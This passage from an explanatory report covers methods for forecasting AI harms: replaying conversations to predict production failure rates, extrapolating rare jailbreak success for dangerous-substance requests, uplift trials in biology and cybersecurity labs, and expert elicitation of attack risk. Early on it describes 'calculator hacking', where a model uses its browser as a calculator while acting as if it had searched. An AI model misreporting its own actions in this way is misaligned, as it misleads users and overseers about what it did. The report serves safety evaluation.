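| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

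The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast was 21 times too low, whereas the previous rate would have been about three times too low as a forecast. A developer who relied on the replay forecast would have thought the problem was almost solved when its rate had roughly tripled.

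### Sources of error in replay

After release, the researchers could also replay GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This allowed them to split each error into two parts:

forecast / observed = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / observed)

The first ratio shows the effect of changes in what users ask, and the second shows the effect of differences between the replay software and the real product. These effects can partly cancel, so a forecast may be close to correct despite both errors.

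The largest errors came mostly from software differences between the replay and the product. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in how they generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed.

Tools such as web search are a more lasting problem, because their results change and a model under test should not act on live systems. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools, then asked a judge model to tell real runs from imitations. At first, the judge mistook the imitation for the real run in 11.6% of cases. When the imitating model could also consult the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

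Changes in what users ask caused less error in this study, but all four models belonged to the same series. Users may ask a model with new abilities for things that appear in no old conversation. Rates also varied from week to week within a release, often by more than they changed between releases. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations, rather than conversations from a longer period like the one they used.

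### Fitting hard-prompt scores to production rates

A developer who has hard-prompt scores and real rates for earlier models can estimate a conversion between them. To give the hard-prompt tests a fair chance, Williams and colleagues fitted this line for each category:

log(production rate) = α × log(hard-prompt failure rate) + β

If α is 1, the production rate is the test failure rate multiplied by a constant. If α is 0.5, a fourfold increase in the test failure rate doubles the production rate. If α is 0, the test failure rate gives no information about the production rate.

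Each line had only three points, one for each earlier model, which is very few for estimating two parameters. For sexual content, the hard-prompt failure rates were 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9%, and the production rates were 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Models with higher failure rates in the test had lower rates in production, so α is about −1. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of the hard prompts, and the line predicted a production rate of 53.9 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 110.2.

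For non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, the line sloped in the expected direction, but GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers added half a failure to the count. The lowest earlier failure rate was 7.7%, so they had to extend the line far beyond the data. The line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

Replay came closer than these fits in six of the nine categories, and the previous model's rate came closer in five. A hard-prompt test can still reveal failures that a random sample would miss, but three earlier models are too few to convert its score into a production rate.

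### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators usually can't get a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through three of the models. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

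The prevalences in Yu and colleagues' formula came from this same dataset. But replay uses the messages themselves, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that a model responds to them as it does to benchmark prompts. That makes replay the better choice for an outside evaluator who can run the model, at least for ordinary chat.

The conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and all involve OpenAI's models, so the forecasts may be worse for other companies' products. The judge used the model's private reasoning to detect behaviours such as deception, but outsiders usually can't read that reasoning. Without it, the average error for those behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

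### Forecasting behaviours too rare to observe

Replay can measure only what appears in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its version to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour never occurs in *n* independent replies, the evaluator can rule out with 95% confidence only rates above about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million replies with no cases.

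Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour in one reply. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may succeed on the next attempt. Evaluators can estimate the elicitation probability by generating many replies. If the behaviour is producing a specific sentence, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. Even if no prompt in a test succeeds, the elicitation probabilities show which ones came closest.

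The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt in a test of, say, 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

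The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, which implies

−log *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

Here *p*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only 1 in *n* prompts exceeds, and *C* and *k* come from the fitted line. Each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *p* by the same factor.

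Suppose that 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. This tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log₁₀ *p* by two thirds, from 6 to 4. If the same ratio holds, the next two tenfold increases give 2.67 and 1.78. The evaluator would therefore expect the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts to elicit the behavior about 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

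The same probabilities also give the chance of at least one success across many prompts when each gets one reply. Small chances add up across prompts, as they do across repeated attempts at a single request. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

### Errors in forecasts of rare behaviours

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts per substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with results for up to 90,000 others. For the chance of at least one success, they simulated up to 500,000 prompts by drawing some more than once. They report average errors in powers of ten, which the table shows as factors. The simpler method assumes that the scores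 follow a normal distribution.

| Quantity forecast | Average error | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability (from 1,000 prompts) | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one success (from 1,000 prompts) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

Some large errors raise these averages. For the most dangerous prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value. The method underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which matters because an underestimate can make an unsafe release look safe.

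A forecast that could be off by a factor of 10 or 50 would be useless for comparing two similar models. But if the alternative is to report zero failures, a developer can still use it to judge whether to expect a failure in the first week or not for years.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is a proxy for useful instructions. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers generated hundreds of replies per prompt and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere in each. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

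The method assumes that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Attackers who learn from their failures will break this assumption. The forecasts also come without an uncertainty range, even though they depend on only ten prompts and an unlucky test can make them misleading. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but they tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would require six.

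An evaluator still needs to know how often users send prompts of the kind tested, because *n* counts only those prompts. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains an attempt to get such instructions, a service with a billion conversations a year will receive 100,000 attempts. If the rate is 1 in a million, it will receive 1,000. With 1,000 attempts, the most dangerous prompt in the earlier example would succeed about 0.01% of the time instead of 1.7%.

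### Severity and what users do next

A rate in real use counts harmful replies but doesn't measure how much harm each one does. In the table for Claude 3 Haiku, unrefused requests for sexual content are about 1,000 times as common as those about self-harm. If the average reply about self-harm does more than 1,000 times as much damage as the average sexual one, self-harm is still the larger problem. The rates don't show whether it does, and many of the sexual replies may be fiction that harms nobody.

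Yu and colleagues also account for severity in a second example, about US teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. They calculate the burden by multiplying the estimated number of conversations by a severity weight between 0 and 1, based on a clinical scale and expert judgement, and by how far the replies fall short of good practice. For conversations about suicide attempts that resulted in injury, the estimated burden was about 14 times as high for an OpenAI model as for an Anthropic one, although both gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of cases.

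The difference comes entirely from exposure, because Yu and colleagues assume that ChatGPT accounts for 59% of use and Claude for 3%. Per conversation, the burden was about a third lower for the OpenAI model. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation, while a health agency deciding which company to contact first needs the total. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure estimates how many teenagers come to harm.

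The number of harmful replies can also differ greatly from the number of people involved. In WildChat, 211 users submitted the most common jailbreak 3,903 times, or more than 18 times each on average. Such repeats may add little to a harm that depends on one person getting the right instructions once, but they may cause a harm such as emotional dependence. Replay can't distinguish these cases because it samples single messages and stops after one reply, before the user has read, believed or acted on it.

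## Measuring the link with trials on people

A harmful reply leads to injury only if someone can use it. That person has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the instructions, and a model's test score measures none of these abilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test, while novices who could consult such models scored 25%. On a different exam, the novices scored 28% with a model, while the best model alone scored 21%.

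To estimate harm, an evaluator needs to know the uplift, which is how much more people achieve with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. A randomised trial can measure uplift directly.

### How an uplift trial works

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest published uplift trial in a biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

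An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group (or "arm") with language models and the internet, and 76 to a control arm with the internet alone. Because the assignment was random, any other differences between the arms, such as in talent, should be due only to chance.

The baseline was access to search engines, videos and online textbooks, which both arms could use. The researchers blocked language models for the control arm only. Four people in that arm later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

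A trial's endpoint is the result that counts as success. A written plan is easy to grade, but it may not work. Hong and colleagues chose a physical endpoint, the completion of three core laboratory tasks, and measured the samples participants submitted against fixed standards.

Blinding prevents researchers' expectations from influencing the results. The participants knew whether they had a model, but the people assessing the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. Registering the endpoint and the analysis before seeing the results prevents researchers from later picking the outcome that looks best. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and the statistical plan before they learned who was in which arm. They lowered one pass mark after the trial had ended, which would have been a serious problem if they had known which arm it favoured, but they were still blinded.

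*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends adding a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone. This condition shows whether people and models achieve something together or people just pass on the model's answer. It is easy to add for written tasks but much harder for hands-on work.

### Two biology studies with different results

Zhang and colleagues gave novices computer-based biology problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Both studies used models from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

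| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Endpoint | Correct answers to problems on a computer | Completion of three laboratory tasks |
| Success without models | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Success with models | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| Effect (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The two effects are on different scales. A risk ratio divides one success rate by the other. An odds ratio does the same with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 5% means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to a success rate of 18%. The abstract of the computer study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but their accuracy was only about 3.5 times the baseline. From a baseline of 50%, the same odds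 ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, or 1.6 times the baseline. An evaluator therefore can't use an odds ratio as a conversion factor without also knowing the baseline.

The computer study has a weaker design. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models, while the other 47 typically did one task in one condition. Participants necessarily knew whether they had models, and those who expected the models to help may have tried harder with them. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain such a large effect, which appeared in seven of the eight sets. The exception was a design task, where people scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so there was less for a model to find.

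Together, the studies show that a large gain on a proxy need not carry over to the task it stands in for. Models more than tripled participants' accuracy on the computer problems, but slightly fewer people finished the laboratory sequence with models than without them. The comparison is rough because the two studies recruited different people and tested different skills.

### What the laboratory trial can rule out

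Only nine people finished the core sequence, four with models and five without, so the interval for the risk ratio is wide. It runs from about 0.25 to 2.6, which excludes a very large effect but not a doubling.

For an estimate of harm, the difference between the success rates matters more than their ratio:

additional successes = people who try × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)

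The observed difference in success rate is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 calculated from the trial's counts. Among 1,000 people attempting the same tasks under the same conditions, access to the models could lead to anywhere from about 100 fewer successes to 70 more.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also expected far more people to succeed than did. At the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which is nearly a doubling when success is this rare. A similar trial would need roughly 250 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from that rate, and about 440 in each arm to have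 the 95% chance that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends.

The same paper advises researchers to choose the smallest uplift that would worry them and test whether the data exclude it, rather than treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Its example is a fivefold increase, which this trial excludes. But the trial offers little reassurance if a doubling would be dangerous.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with a language model are 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. People with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and they succeeded about six days sooner on the easiest core task. The pooled analysis gives a reason to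 expect some uplift but doesn't establish it, because its interval includes no effect and the researchers devised the analysis after seeing the results.

Very small trials can also wrongly suggest that a model has given people a new ability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes reporting uplift as assisted performance divided by unassisted performance. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, this ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new ability. But if 6.6% of people can succeed unaided, a control arm of ten will contain no successes about half the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, and the groups in that trial had 8 to 10 people. Anthropic had graders score written plans, which avoids zeros in the denominator but makes the endpoint more like a test answer.

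### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practice or by watching others. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But the researchers had expected one core task to be hard because it requires tacit skill, and it turned out to be the easiest. More people than expected completed it without models (55.3%), and it also gave the strongest evidence that models help (68.8% succeeded with them). A lack of tacit skill therefore can't be the whole explanation.

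Another possible explanation is that the novices used the models poorly. Two in five people in the model arm never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Heavier users were not clearly more successful on the easiest core task, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because people chose how much to use the models and those in difficulty may have asked more questions.

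The models also gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined how much this mattered in one task that began with a choice of materials. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model arm as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

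Many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 people used the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt. If the 12 successes came from these 29, the success rate for the manual part was 41%. Some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway, and the reanalysis covers only the model arm. But the reanalysis shows that many people failed before manual skill could decide the outcome.

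The data can't fully separate wrong advice from poor elicitation, because a vague question can produce a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled low-quality prompts much worse than models from 2026. A future trial could separate the causes by adding two arms, one with more training in using the models and one with a correct written plan but no model. If people with the correct plan still failed, a lack of manual skill would be the likely obstacle.

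Low completion is a different kind of explanation because it limited what the trial could detect. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, the trial would probably have missed it.

### Results with newer models

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, so its results describe the models available that summer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. That makes greater uplift plausible, but the finding is about the models' advice, and the reanalysis did not include a repeat of the laboratory work with a newer model.

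Evidence from written plans supports the same conclusion. Anthropic tested how well people could write virology protocols with help from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. According to *Section 2* of the system card, the document describing the model's safety tests, these protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than with Opus 4.6, so either progress between models is not steady or the measurement is noisy.

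In the card for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. This conclusion is much stronger than the 2025 trial could support, but it is the company's overall judgement and concerns people with far more resources than the trial's novices.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found substantial uplift in written work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol were 4.7 times as high (interval 2.8 to 7.9) for non-experts with models as for people using only the internet. The institute tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check its grading. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes success as almost five times more likely with models, which again confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the control group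 had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate with models, which is 2.7 times the control group's rate.

Transformer also reports that in AISI's internal studies, novices with access to models can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This suggests that the low success rates in Active Site's trial do not apply to every task or model. But to measure the uplift, we would also need to know how many novices succeed at those tasks without a model.

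A cybersecurity trial had the same difficulty as Active Site's. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people on hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but estimates of uplift on complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most at the first steps, as they did in the laboratory.

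New benchmarks can't replace an updated trial. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that test how well AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. These tasks are closer to real work than textbook questions are, but they still measure what the model can do alone.

### Cost, delay and the disappearing control group

Time is a bigger obstacle than money to repeating the laboratory trial. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, between the $0.4 million and $2.9 million he gives for two biology benchmarks. The trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The paper appeared six months after the last session.

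He proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do, and relying on the benchmarks in between. This works only if a developer can act on a bad result after release, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes forecasting uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores. At two trials a year, three years would yield only six results, far too few to estimate many weights. Testing several models in each trial would help. The METR essay notes that adding a model is simple once participants are in place, but estimating each model's uplift separately would still take more people.

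Trials also need people who are willing to work without AI, and such people are becoming harder to find. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which many software developers declined to take part because they might have to do tasks without AI. If those who benefit most from AI stay away, the study will underestimate the uplift. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part.

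One solution is to give every participant a model and vary which one they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. This comparison measures the newer model's uplift over the older one. To estimate its uplift over no AI, an evaluator would have to combine this result with an earlier trial of the older model, and the estimate would be reliable only if the two trials had similar tasks and participants.

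### Volunteers and malicious actors

Even trials that use harmless substitute tasks raise ethical questions. Hong and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board, and a separate group of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing the results. Registering a trial publicly can also reveal sensitive methods, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that national AI institutes keep a registry with restricted access.

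Some differences between the volunteers and likely attackers lower the results, and others raise them. Most volunteers in the laboratory trial were undergraduates. They worked alone for about 20 hours a week, and the rules forbade them to study the subject at home. A determined attacker could work longer, recruit skilled helpers and spend months learning to use the models. But the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory, and the volunteers did not have to obtain materials or hide from the police. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

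Motivation may affect the uplift too. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped novices partly by encouraging them to keep going. Attackers who are already determined would gain less from encouragement, though they might make more use of the technical help.

The safeguards in a trial also have to match the harm being estimated. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, which suits an estimate for attackers who can get around them. In the cybersecurity trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. But in the computer-based biology study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. An evaluator who applies uplift measured without safeguards to ordinary users of a protected product will probably overestimate the harm.

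Experts are a separate case because they need less help and may be able to do more with it. The METR essay calls for trials with teams of experts, but experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Even a trial with ideal participants would measure only how often people succeed when they try, so estimating how many people would try requires other evidence.

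## Asking experts for the conversion

When no data connect a proxy with quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage each attack does, an evaluator can ask experts to estimate the conversion. In a structured method called expert elicitation, experts give numerical estimates with ranges, explain them, and usually revise them after seeing each other's. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

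### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a six-step method for turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

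The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations, of which Murray and colleagues kept nine, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They dropped combinations that were unrealistic or in which they expected AI to make little difference. That makes sense for finding dangers, but the nine scenarios therefore can't show how often AI raises risk in general.

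The second step is to split each scenario into risk factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack has several stages, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of succeeding at each stage, given success at the stage before.

Next, the researchers estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, using incident reports, police and industry figures, and case studies. A specialist then reviews the estimates. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, SaferAI sent one of them twelve probabilities with supporting reasons, after secretly falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. He disputed all three. This is reassuring about the reviewer, but he can't make up for the data that are missing because attackers seldom publish their failures and victims often keep quiet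 about attacks.

The fourth step is to choose benchmarks to indicate what a model can do. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither tests how well a model deceives people, yet the phishing estimates also depend on these hacking benchmarks. The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated damage most in the phishing scenario.

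In the last two steps, experts estimate how each factor changes with a model's benchmark performance, and a computer simulation combines their answers.

### Turning an expert's answer into a distribution

The experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to complete a given stage of an attack, assuming that a certain benchmark task is the hardest the model can solve. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts should also consider what else such a model could probably do, because the benchmark task may have little to do with the attack.

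The experts repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each time, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They choose their own confidence level because this tends to reduce overconfidence. They then discuss the answers in a workshop, which is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement. After the discussion, they estimate everything again.

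One scenario with ten factors requires 50 such sets of answers from each expert, which can take up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted.

The researchers fit a curve to each answer so that they can use it in a simulation. For a probability they use a beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose an expert's best guess is 40%, and the expert is 80% confident that the true value is between 25% and 60%. A beta distribution with parameters 5 and 7 fits this well, because it peaks at 40% and has about 79% of its weight between the bounds.

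Quantities have no natural upper limit, so the researchers use a PERT distribution, a related curve with a lowest value *a*, a peak *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose an expert's best guess is that 100 groups will attempt an attack, and the expert is 80% confident that the number is between 60 and 300. The fitted curve has to extend beyond those bounds, from about 20 to 600. Its mean is (20 + 400 + 600) / 6 = 170, which is 70% higher than the best guess because the expert thinks the number could be much larger but not much smaller. An evaluator who multiplied best guesses would not account for this difference.

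The simulation then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution that reflects each expert's uncertainty and the differences between experts. Two simplifications could make the results too low. The experts estimate uncertainty about averages, which may leave out rare catastrophes, and the model doesn't connect the number of attackers with their chance of success, although an easier attack would probably attract more people.

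### Disagreement about quantities

The nine experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. But their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they probably had different ideas of what a very capable model would change.

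Some individual answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task on a benchmark. The width of an expert's range wasn't a reliable sign of doubt either. For some experts, estimates further from the group average came with wider ranges (a correlation of 0.8), but for others the two were almost unrelated (0.08).

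For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare these simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%.

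Close agreement on probabilities is therefore not enough. If the simulated experts put all three quantities in the formula 70% too low, the estimated damage would be about 37 times too low, even if their probability of success were exactly right. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts in some cases predicted an increase in damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

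In two of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. One explanation, offered by the simulated experts, is that unreliable tools could slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also point out that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. In the example with 100 groups, replacing the range of 60 to 300 with one of 80 to 120 would lower the average from 170 to about 100. This would reduce the estimated damage by about 40% without any change in the best guess.

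Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help set priorities and show the direction of change. Even these uses need care, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts and the direction may be wrong in two of them. The estimates also assume that attackers can use a model's full abilities despite its safeguards, and that defenders don't improve.

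An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), shows more clearly why experts disagree. It used only Cybench and asked about a single stage of one attack scenario. The experts started from a 25% chance that a criminal group would complete this stage without AI. Seven experts answered all the questions, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood them. The estimated chance rose to between 30% and 35% with the models available at the time, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

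Much of that spread came from disagreement between two discussion groups. For the fourth of five tasks, the final estimates were 55% to 60% in one group and 33% in the other. The baseline was 25%, so the first group expected about four times as much uplift as the second.

Both groups had the same information about the model. The first reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that such puzzles are tidy and isolated, whereas a real operation involves many connected problems. With so few people, the split may partly reflect how each conversation happened to go. But it does show that the important question is how much a model that solves such puzzles would help in a real operation, and testing on another set of puzzles wouldn't settle it. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring the stages more directly,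 for example with uplift trials.

### Two conversions for outbreak risk

Biological attacks are so rare that even estimates of the baseline risk rest mostly on judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if, by early 2026, an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. Twenty-two generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

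OpenAI's o3 had already matched that team by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. This does not establish that the risk had reached 1.5%. People who expect a result after 2030 but are asked to imagine it in early 2026 will probably imagine faster AI progress in general, so their forecast reflects that progress as well as the test result. Active Site's laboratory trial, which included o3 among its models, found no clear benefit for novices.

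Another answer suggests that the experts weren't applying a consistent conversion. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That ability is much closer to the harm than a test score is, so the estimate should have been higher than the one for the test score, but it was slightly lower. The difference is small and may be noise. Safeguards made a bigger difference, as the median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

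Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a narrower event, an epidemic that a lone attacker or very small group starts deliberately. Like SaferAI, he multiplies factors, including how many people have a relevant background, what share of them could make a virus and avoid being stopped, what share would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would lead to an epidemic.

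His conversion has two conditions. A randomised trial must find that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. AI must also help people write attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. If both happen and nobody adds safeguards, he estimates the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for the first figure and 0.15% to 13% for the second.

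Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers, which gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, presents these figures as Righetti's own, but in the full report they are the reviewers' medians. The reviewers had read a draft with his estimates and reasons, which probably drew their answers towards his, but some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same factor still didn't overlap.

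The factors show what the result depends on. In Righetti's scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly able people are less likely to try than trained biologists are. He also assumes that AI doubles the share of able people who try, except among trained biologists. Without that doubling, his central values imply that the risk rises about 4.5 times. One reviewer considered raising this factor but decided that doing so was too speculative. Testing the AI model could not settle the factor's value, because it depends on what people want.

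Splitting a risk into many factors can also bias the answer, because people who estimate each factor separately may forget that the factors are related. Righetti gives the example of the few graduates who could make a virus. They would probably be unusually skilled and determined, and therefore also harder to catch. If reviewers overlook this, the product of their estimates will be too low. He also asked reviewers for an overall estimate, which could differ from the product, but one replied that the two factors were too closely connected to estimate this way.

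### Testing the forecasters

A forecast of a rare epidemic can't be checked soon, but related forecasts could be checked against the results of the Active Site trial. Before those results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts how many novices would complete the trial's core laboratory tasks. The table shows some of the median forecasts.

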